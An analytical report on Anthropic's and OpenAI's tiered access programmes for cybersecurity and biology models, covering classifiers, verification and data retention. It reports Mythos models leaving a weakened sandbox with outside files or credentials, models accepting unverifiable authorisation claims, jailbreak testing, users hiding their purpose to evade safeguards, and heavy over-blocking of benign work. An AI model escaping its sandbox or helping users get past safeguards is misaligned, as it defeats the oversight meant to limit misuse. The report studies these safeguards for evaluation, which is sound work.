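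*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented the 217 as the result of Project Glasswing, which is misleading because the ledger covers only Anthropic's open-source scans and leaves out everything that partners repaired in their own products. The dashboard's figure for the same date, 629, may be higher because Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw from the ledger until the flaw's disclosure deadline has passed. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, although Anthropic had not reported most of them to anyone who could fix them.

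VulnCheck has a stronger case on accuracy. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine. These reports are a small sample from one project, and they don't directly contradict the 94.2 percent because VulnCheck attributes them to OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service that sends findings to projects without human review.

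Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmation rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the affected code. A confirmed flaw therefore may not need repair. Severity ratings can also mislead. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for only 62.4 percent.

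### The head start and its critics

Anthropic's main argument for Glasswing is that defenders need a head start to fix flaws before attackers can use similarly capable models to exploit them. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

This argument depends on flaws being fixed, so it is strongest for companies that can repair their own code and distribute the updates. It is weaker for open-source software, where a one-year head start may be too short to complete three years of patches. The Atlantic Council article argues that efforts to secure open-source software only by finding and reporting flaws will probably fail if they ignore whether projects can respond.

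The choice of partners can also be criticised. Most of the launch partners were large companies with their own security teams, and some sold security products. Early access could give them an advantage over smaller competitors as well as over attackers. Defenders that Anthropic didn't invite couldn't use the model.

Anthropic replies that fixing widely used software protects everyone who relies on it, including people without access to the model. This argument is persuasive for a browser or an operating system, but less so for a small hospital's custom software, which no partner maintains. Anthropic partly addressed this gap in June by adding healthcare and utility organisations, and in August by offering Mythos 5 through products that smaller organisations may already use.

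Others doubted that the model was as exceptional as Anthropic claimed. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. It objects that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in appearing to have the most powerful model. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to RTTNews.

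Anthropic had already explained in its May report that publishing its partners' findings before users had installed the patches would put those users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a flaw, but not to withhold the methods used to calculate a total or the number of flaws each partner fixed. Anthropic's public ledger should make some of the claims easier to check as the deadlines pass.

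Some evidence from outside Anthropic also indicated that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, and the security company XBOW called it a significant improvement over every existing model on a test of web exploits. Mythos Preview ranked first on two academic benchmarks for writing exploits, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although Anthropic had supported the development of both.

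These results mostly concern carrying out attacks, while the Schneier post disputes the model's advantage in finding flaws. Anthropic wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they could not exploit flaws as effectively. The exploit tests therefore support Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview better than the thousands of flaws it emphasised at launch do.

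VulnCheck instead looked for signs that attackers were using the flaws. By November it had linked 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, and it knew of attacks exploiting only two of those vulnerabilities. VulnCheck treats this as a reason to doubt the danger, but few attacks would also be expected if defenders find and fix flaws before attackers learn of them. Judging how dangerous a public release would have been requires knowing what attackers could have done with the model itself.

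## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited misuse by keeping the whole model from the public. On 9 June 2026 it began withholding only some of a model's abilities, releasing one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released in September, Fable and Mythos have identical weights. Fable therefore has all of Mythos's hacking ability, and only the safeguards keep the public from using it.

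A week before the June launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for such a release. At the launch, it said that months of work had made its safeguards robust enough. It didn't explain what had changed during that week, but it admitted that it had put speed ahead of precision, so the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

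Using one model for both tiers avoids the cost of maintaining two, which was Wybitul's main objection to separate models. Anthropic can also move a customer between tiers by changing a setting. But an attacker who gets past Fable's classifiers reaches the full model.

### How Fable handles a risky request

Fable's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also look for jailbreak attempts and signs of distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. If they flag a request, an older Opus model answers instead of Fable, and the user sees a notice about the switch.

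At launch, Opus 4.8 answered all the flagged requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released on 9 November, lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity even though it had since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, presumably because a weaker model is less useful to an attacker. The switch to a fallback model is automatic in most Claude applications, but companies that connect their own software to Claude have to set it up themselves.

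A fallback model makes false positives less disruptive. A programmer whose harmless request gets flagged still receives an answer, though a worse one, so Anthropic can block more borderline requests before users find the product too frustrating. The fallback also limits an attacker whose request is flagged to what Opus 4.8 will provide.

After a temporary suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block. It sorts requests into four categories:

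| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing malware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
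| Benign | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Criminal attacks use much the same steps, and a classifier can't check for permission, so Fable blocks this work for everyone. Anthropic also blocks help with evading security software. It acknowledges that defenders regularly practise this, but judges that attackers gain far more from the help.

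The rule on finding flaws depends on what other widely available models can do. If they can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable to find and fix it too. If only Fable can, the classifiers are supposed to block the request. The rule is a sensible way to limit the advantage Fable gives attackers, but it seems very hard to apply, because the classifier would have to judge how difficult a flaw is to find before the model has found it. Anthropic simplified the rule in version 5.1, which lets all users look for flaws in source code.

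Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block requests that only resemble high-risk ones. It calls this the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin blocks more disguised attacks but also more innocent questions. Some of the benign work in the table falls within the margin, including malware analysis, which the Cyber Verification Program lists among the uses of its lowest tier. One benefit of that tier is therefore fewer mistaken blocks for security teams, and Anthropic would like to eliminate those mistakes for everyone.

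### Fewer blocks, and the question of robustness

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Like Wybitul's estimate for pathogen questions, this average hides large differences between users. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the magazine CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 sent routine work to Opus 4.8. The tasks involved incident response, intruder detection and basic forensics, according to a copy of the article on longform.social. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so Lee is a good example of a user whom the classifiers shouldn't interrupt, although his is only one person's account.

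Later versions block users less often. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though it was still more likely to block users than Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in Anthropic's early testing in its own applications, version 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall, 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology.

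Judging from these percentages, about three quarters of the older version's blocks concerned cybersecurity, assuming nearly all the blocks concerned either cybersecurity or biology (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55). The estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded and some blocks concern distillation, but it suggests that cybersecurity users, or people whose work looked like theirs, had most of the trouble with Fable 5.1.

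A classifier can block fewer requests because it has fewer false positives or because it misses more attacks, so a fall in blocks doesn't by itself show that false positives fell. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The old classifier blocks 20,000 requests, including 95 of the harmful ones. The new one blocks 9,000, which is 55 percent fewer. It might still catch 95 harmful requests, or it might catch only 50, in which case ten times as many would get through. Harmful requests are so rare that missing more of them barely changes the total number of blocks.

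Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, but Help Net Security reports this claim without test results. The claim is plausible, because a classifier with a wide safety margin blocks many harmless requests and could let more of them through if it became better at recognising them. But Anthropic could also have blocked fewer requests by narrowing the margin, which would have made some attacks easier.

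More evidence has been published for earlier versions. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding problems. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works across many tasks. Outside testing organisations hadn't found one for long agentic tasks either, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, some of which used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

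These results are encouraging, but the partner's test used single requests, and determined attackers can keep trying. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could go back or start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, some as basic as encrypting files on a remote computer, and Anthropic hadn't yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks.

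Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out its having found jailbreaks rated "high", one level down. Anthropic's draft severity scale has five levels, from informational to critical, based on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

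The most direct way to check the claim about version 5.2 would be to run the same attacks against both versions and publish the share each blocks. A new bug bounty would also help, since attacks that worked poorly against the old classifiers may work well against the new ones.

### Three tiers for security work

Security workers who need more than Fable allows can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Until October, the program had a single level and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's September approval notice to a user at Fintable, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), states that basic penetration testing, red teaming (mock attacks on an organisation) and bug bounty work would no longer be blocked by default. Mythos was available separately through Glasswing.

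On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes and created three tiers. All of them include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The differences are in what the safeguards let each customer do:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Also authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Also testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
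| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The lowest tier has the widest range of applicants. NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement, lists regional hospitals, municipal utilities, small security firms, open-source maintainers, and individual researchers who have reported vulnerabilities before. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects most such organisations to need only the defensive tier. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without another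 review for the models they already use.

The security requirements rise with the tier. For Red Team Access, the organisation has to attest that it uses logins that resist phishing, gives staff company accounts and devices, controls what its network can connect to, and carries out background checks. Specialized Access also requires a single login system for all services and malware protection on managed devices. Background checks may stop an organisation from giving access to a dishonest employee, and the login rules make it harder for an outsider to take over an honest employee's account.

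Anthropic also asks for evidence of experience. An in-house red team has to document its organisation's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also has to show that its testers are competent, using their certificates, public research or a redacted report. An established testing firm needs only one item from a list that includes industry accreditation and a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. Such a credit is decent evidence of skill but much weaker evidence of good intentions, since a capable criminal could earn one too.

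Some uses remain off limits in every tier. Besides the extortion, data destruction and denial-of-service attacks already mentioned, Anthropic bans physical damage, election interference, and any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. The last rule will not catch attackers who keep their purpose to themselves. Red Team users still face real-time blocks on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

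Under the new structure, individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so an independent bug hunter whom the old programme would have approved for basic penetration testing can't get that work unblocked on the new models. People approved under the old programme keep their settings on the older models.

By October, the choice of tier also mattered more than the choice between Mythos and Opus. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent. Opus 5.5 is a general model, so ordinary customers could already buy access, with stricter safeguards, to a model with more underlying skill on this test than the restricted Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 moved ahead again in November, with 76.3 percent.

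Verification does not stop a model from going beyond its instructions, which was also a problem with OpenAI's agents. Anthropic tested for this behavior in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. This is a large improvement in a few months, but the first partners to use Mythos 5 had a model that was prone to leaving its sandbox when doing so helped it complete a task.

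### How a small testing firm would apply

A hypothetical three-year-old penetration-testing firm has nine employees and works mostly for shops and local manufacturers. It has no industry accreditation, and none of its staff has been credited with a published vulnerability. The firm uses Claude through a Team plan, which is eligible only for Defense Access, so it first has to open an Enterprise account or one on the Claude Console, where developers connect to the API. It chooses the Console.

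An administrator completes the application in Anthropic's Verification Portal. Anthropic has a separate set of requirements for small firms without the usual credentials:

- a business registration that is at least one year old
- public information about the firm's testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

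The administrator links to the certification body's register, because a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough proof for Anthropic. The firm also has to attest that it has the security controls required for Red Team Access, which may be harder for a company this small to arrange than the evidence. If its testers work on their own laptops or it has never run background checks, it has to fix that before it can truthfully apply.

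If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants that access while it reviews the rest of the application. The firm can start analysing malware from its own network within a few days. Red Team Access should take about two weeks, though Anthropic says demand is slowing reviews.

Approval at that point covers only work on the firm's own systems, but almost all its income comes from testing other people's. The firm therefore has to register its service separately, explain who operates Claude and what clients receive, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. If both reviews meet their targets, the firm could start using Claude for client work about three weeks after applying. Anthropic can remove the firm from the programme if it serves clients without this approval.

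The administrator then creates a separate workspace, adds the testers, and switches off API keys there. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 users. This firm has only nine employees, but a larger one that exceeded the limit would lose access in every workspace until it removed enough people.

A clothing retailer now hires the firm to test its online shop. A tester asks Mythos whether two flaws in the shop's software would together expose the customer database, and Mythos writes an exploit that shows they would. The firm's staff review a report before the retailer receives it. The retailer never prompts Claude or sees its raw output, because Anthropic's rules for this kind of service forbid both. If the retailer asked for a demonstration with real ransomware and the firm passed the request to Mythos, the safeguards should block it. The firm also couldn't sell clients a tool that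 lets them direct Claude themselves, because Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for such products.

Anthropic has checked the firm's existence, competence and recent work, but it can't tell from the prompt whether the retailer agreed to the test. It asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. The list for small testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, although they too may test only systems they have permission to assess.

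A criminal group could meet the listed requirements by registering a company, waiting a year, hiring two certified testers and doing at least one genuine job. That should deter most opportunists, but a patient, well-funded group might decide that a model that writes exploits is worth the effort and money. To stop such a group, Anthropic has to rely much more on monitoring what the company does after approval.

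### The test of the three settings

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Opus 5.5 the same offensive tasks under different safeguards. It used ten CyScenarioBench challenges and made five attempts at each, which gives 50 trials per setting. Help Net Security reports these results:

| Access | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
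| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The 34 successes are 68 percent of the trials. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) compares this with the 67.6 percent that Opus 5.5 scored without safeguards. That percentage of 50 trials would be 33.8 successes, so Anthropic must have calculated it from a different number of attempts or in a different way. The two figures are still close enough to conclude that users lose little or no capability on tasks like these under Red Team Access.

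The safeguards blocked every trial run without access. Defense Access still blocked 92 percent of the offensive trials, as it should, since the tier is for defenders. All four unblocked trials succeeded, so the low success rate comes from the safeguards and not from any difficulty the model had with the tasks. But four is a small number, and with five attempts per challenge, all four could have come from a single challenge that the classifiers failed to recognise. If so, a user with Defense Access could perhaps repeat that kind of attack reliably.

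The results also indicate that the classifiers provided most of the protection. Once they stopped blocking, Opus 5.5 carried out the attacks about as often as it did with no safeguards, so its own training added little resistance on these tasks. In OpenAI's August test, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly everything even without its outer safeguards. The tests used different tasks, and a model may be more willing to help when a benchmark presents the work as legitimate. But on this evidence, an attacker who got past Anthropic's classifiers would meet much less resistance from the model itself.

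Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. GTG-1002 used this kind of claim in 2025. This is convenient for verified penetration testers, because the model doesn't keep asking for proof that it couldn't check anyway. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, so its classifiers have to compensate for this weakness.

Help Net Security and ETV Bharat don't describe any attempt in the test to disguise the requests or split them into harmless-looking parts. The 50 blocks are therefore strong evidence that the safeguards stop plain requests, but weak evidence that they would stop skilled attackers. The test also doesn't measure whether Defense Access makes defensive work easier. Anthropic warns that the tier will sometimes still block malware analysis, and a customer deciding whether to apply would want to know how often.

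CyScenarioBench also doesn't measure who passes verification. Anthropic chose the setting for each trial itself, so nobody had to apply. A criminal who obtained Red Team Access would get the same 34 successes out of 50 as an honest tester, and the benchmark can't show how many such people Anthropic admits or how quickly it catches them. ETV Bharat reports that the results gave Anthropic confidence that it could safely share advanced skills with more defenders. The results justify confidence that the tiers unlock roughly the right tasks, but the safety of sharing those tasks more widely also depends on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

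### Data retention and confidentiality

In June Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including when customers reach them through another company's cloud. The data help Anthropic detect misuse and find and correct false positives. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looks at the data, to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on them.

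Many business customers had previously chosen zero data retention, often because they handle other people's secrets. Retention is a bigger problem for security work, where a penetration tester's prompts may describe, step by step, how to break into a client's network through a flaw the client hasn't fixed yet. The tester's contract may forbid sharing this with anyone. A month of such prompts from many security firms would be very valuable to a thief, so retention creates a new target while helping to protect others.

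Anthropic's early solution was to separate the data. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* told API customers with zero retention that they could do their security work in a separate workspace with retention turned on. This protected a customer's other data but not its security work, which was often the most sensitive part.

The newer proposal, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps prompts and answers in cloud storage that the customer controls, and runs Anthropic's automated monitoring on them there. Axios reported in September that Anthropic considered this protection equivalent to zero data retention. By November the system was in private testing with customers including Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. Until it is ready, organisations with an exemption can keep using the models with zero retention.

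During this transition, an exempt organisation with Red Team Access faces few real-time blocks, and Anthropic has no stored prompts to review. This is the weakest combination of safeguards in the programme. OpenAI limits zero-retention use of its permissive cybersecurity models for this reason. Anthropic allows this combination only for an organisation's internal work. That restriction reduces the risk if the exempt customers are large companies Anthropic knows well, but it would do little against an intruder who had taken over one of their accounts.

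Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should reduce this gap, because the monitor would have a history to examine. But the Cyber Verification Program normally requires a human to review flagged conversations, and it is hard to decide who that should be. If Anthropic's staff read the prompts, some confidential material leaves the customer's control, but if the customer's own staff read them, a dishonest customer can clear itself. Anthropic says it limits access through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because this review is not supported there.

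## Biology: unlocking life-science capabilities for verified researchers

Fable's classifiers also cover biology, where Anthropic began with a much broader filter. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which announced a narrower filter on 7 August, explains that Anthropic would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic expected the original filter to frustrate biologists but judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

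Anthropic and OpenAI now let verified life scientists past some of these blocks. Their programmes resemble the ones for security workers, but biology is the harder case.

### How biology differs from cybersecurity

Project Glasswing relied on people being able to fix software. If a model helps someone find a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can send out a patch within weeks. A vaccine for a new disease usually takes far longer to develop, and then someone has to manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people. A head start still has some value for defenders. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme in which OpenAI pays for selected developers and government partners to use its life-science model for early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. But these defences would mostly limit an outbreak, whereas a patch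 can remove a flaw before anyone exploits it.

The worst case is also more harmful in biology than in hacking. Redwood Research was willing to let through many criminal hacking queries because each one does limited damage. A similar allowance doesn't make sense for biological weapons, because a single success could be the catastrophe the developer is trying to prevent.

Attempts at misuse are also much rarer in biology than in cybersecurity. Criminals attack software every day, so a developer can study real attacks and adjust its safeguards. Very few people try to make a biological weapon. If a developer sees no attempts in a year, it can't tell whether its safeguards worked, and OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-2. There is some reason to think capable groups exist. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain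 active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic also argues that biological misuse is becoming more plausible because materials and standard laboratory equipment are easier to obtain, which makes know-how a more important barrier.

Most of the work a biology filter blocks is ordinary research. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous organisms and toxins therefore blocks much of the work on treating the harm they do.

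A penetration tester can show a contract with the system's owner, but nobody can give equivalent permission for research on a pathogen. Whether the research is legitimate depends on its purpose, precautions and oversight, and scientists' institutions usually provide the precautions and oversight. This is probably why applicants to the biology programmes have to answer so many questions about their institution.

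### What the developers and a trial found about the risk

In its assessments, Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the user couldn't find elsewhere. The model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and can give practical support on others. In its June system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

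OpenAI has treated some of its models as High in biology since July 2025, starting with ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution, and said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These are the companies' own judgements, and they rest largely on tests of what a model knows or can do on a computer. Hong and colleagues instead ran a randomised laboratory trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

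If the two groups were about the same size, those percentages correspond to four people and five people. With so few successes, the trial can rule out a very large benefit but not a moderate one. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

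The trial is good evidence that AI models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the 2026 programmes, because participants used mid-2025 models and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger ones. The trial also studied novices, while Anthropic's June finding was about well-resourced groups, which may already employ people who can do the laboratory work, so both findings could be correct.

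Novices acting alone would struggle to pass as a research institution, so even basic verification should stop most of them. A state programme, however, can apply through a real institute with real scientists. If such groups are now the main danger, the people a developer most wants to exclude are among those best able to qualify.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported cases that illustrate the problem. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, some requests to Claude came through a platform that served many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers tried to hide the purpose of their work to avoid triggering Claude's safeguards. In one case, a scientist wanted help drafting a grant proposal to genetically modify a virus.

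A check of employment or qualifications would probably not have excluded these people, since they appear to have been working scientists. Anthropic's direct customer was the platform, so vetting it would have revealed little about the person typing. But the cases are weak evidence that anyone was building a weapon. Scientists modify viruses for legitimate reasons, and a researcher might disguise a harmless request because the filter kept blocking it. A Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, notes that Anthropic's findings met some scepticism.

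### OpenAI's programmes for life scientists

OpenAI offers organisations several ways to get fuller help with biology. The most open is a public form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, through which organisations apply to use the company's general models for biological work. The applicant must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval or at any time afterwards.

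OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a narrower route for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety controls, security and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas.

OpenAI also introduced a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026 and describes it as its most capable for life-science research. OpenAI's *Request access* invites eligible institutions to apply for a research preview. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve the model for organisations that work on improving human health, conduct legitimate research, and have strong security and governance.

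Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program. The four routes compare as follows:

| Route | Who may apply | What approval gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose mission fits the research | General models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI, Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed dual-use answers |
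| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind preview | Eligible research institutions | The specialised life-science model |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards |

In the terms of its public form, OpenAI asks the organisation to attest that it has a misconduct policy and a way to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. The terms also cover controls against insider threats: regular access reviews, a division of duties so that no one person holds too much power, and background checks where appropriate. A named person must be responsible for watching for insider threats and overseeing how staff use the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

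OpenAI asks security companies to restrict access to staff who need it, but its biology terms deal in more detail with how an institution supervises its own people. That seems sensible, because a university or drug company is unlikely to be a front for a weapons programme but may employ thousands of people. OpenAI can't assess them all, so it relies on the institution to notice an employee who behaves strangely.

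A large drug company can document these controls more easily than a small laboratory can. The organisation itself attests to the controls, so their value depends on whether OpenAI checks them and on what the organisation would lose by lying. As in the cybersecurity programme, the organisation must pay if misuse of its access leads a third party to sue OpenAI, although government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to accept this term.

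The list of permitted uses is broad. It includes vaccine and drug development, public health, genomics, regulatory work, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means assessing a biotechnology company before investing in it or buying it. Many honest users can therefore qualify without running a laboratory. But the list also excludes few plausible cover stories, so checking an applicant's stated purpose can't screen out many dishonest applicants by itself.

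Even after approving researchers for its Special Access Program, OpenAI blocks responses associated with weaponisation or other acute risks and monitors for abuse. The hard cases, such as Wybitul's question about viral surface proteins, lie between these blocked responses and ordinary biology. A permissive tier is useful only if it allows answers to some of these questions, which means accepting some of the risk.

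### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic made exceptions for trusted biologists before it had a formal programme. It said in a 2025 document about its safeguards that some users could get answers its classifiers would otherwise restrict. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether each user's organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might also be eligible for exemptions.

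Reviewing users by hand can work for a few institutions, but Fable's much broader filter affected far more researchers. On 27 August Anthropic announced that it was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The Life Sciences Verification Program was still an invite-only beta in early September, and Anthropic had described its vetting only at a high level, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the life-science consultancy IntuitionLabs. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised to open enrolment to scientists soon. By 9 November organisations could apply, and NDTV Profit (2026) quotes Anthropic as seeking those pursuing "beneficial applications" in biomedical research.

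Five months passed between the release of Fable 5 and that announcement. For most of that time, biologists could not use the model's full abilities unless Anthropic had invited them, however good their credentials. In August Anthropic opened 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists, and required the head of each laboratory to verify that they worked at an academic or nonprofit research institution. This check did not assess whether scientists should have the stronger model, and biologists and chemists who passed it were still limited to Opus models.

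The programme now covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, with safeguards that permit more biology than the default tier. Some safeguards still apply to approved users. IntuitionLabs reports that Mythos 5.1 still ran classifiers in the same categories as Fable but applied a different threshold for trusted users.

Including Opus makes the programme more useful than access to Mythos alone. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 percent on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common task in drug research. Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1 percent and Mythos 5.2 85.1 percent. For this kind of work, permission to use a model fully may matter more to researchers than which of these models they use.

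Drug companies may find data retention harder to accept, because their prompts can contain unpublished compounds or trial results. Anthropic mentions its temporary exemption from 30-day retention only for customers of the Cyber Verification Program, not for life scientists. This would be consistent with the difference in risk, since a biological project split into separate requests could take months and would be very difficult to recognise without a record of the earlier ones.

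Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the field. Business Standard reports that Anthropic plans to run its own early-stage drug programmes, has built a laboratory, and bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. The company says the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery and that its drug programmes will focus on areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive. Even so, it may end up deciding whether a competing drug developer can use a model that Anthropic's own scientists use freely. Clear published criteria would make it easier to see that these decisions are based on safety.

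### What the blocks cost scientists

Anthropic's August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own testing. Patients could more often get help from Fable with laboratory results and symptoms, students with biology lessons, and health workers with clinical tasks. To make this change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier.

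According to Anthropic figures reported by IntuitionLabs, the update reduced total fallbacks by 67 percent on the Claude website and app, 55 percent in Cowork (a tool for office tasks), 17 percent in Claude Code and 7 percent on the platform for developers. These figures allow a rough estimate of the biology filter's share of fallbacks. If biology fallbacks fell by 85 percent in each product and other fallbacks stayed the same, biology had caused about 79 percent of all fallbacks on the website and app (67 divided by 85) but only about 20 percent in Claude Code, so the filter had mostly been interrupting the general public.

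Anthropic reported a further drop of about 40 percent in biology blocks for Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.1 kept the gains from August and people asked similar questions, that drop brought blocks to about 9 percent of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.6). This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the two reductions in different sets of products.

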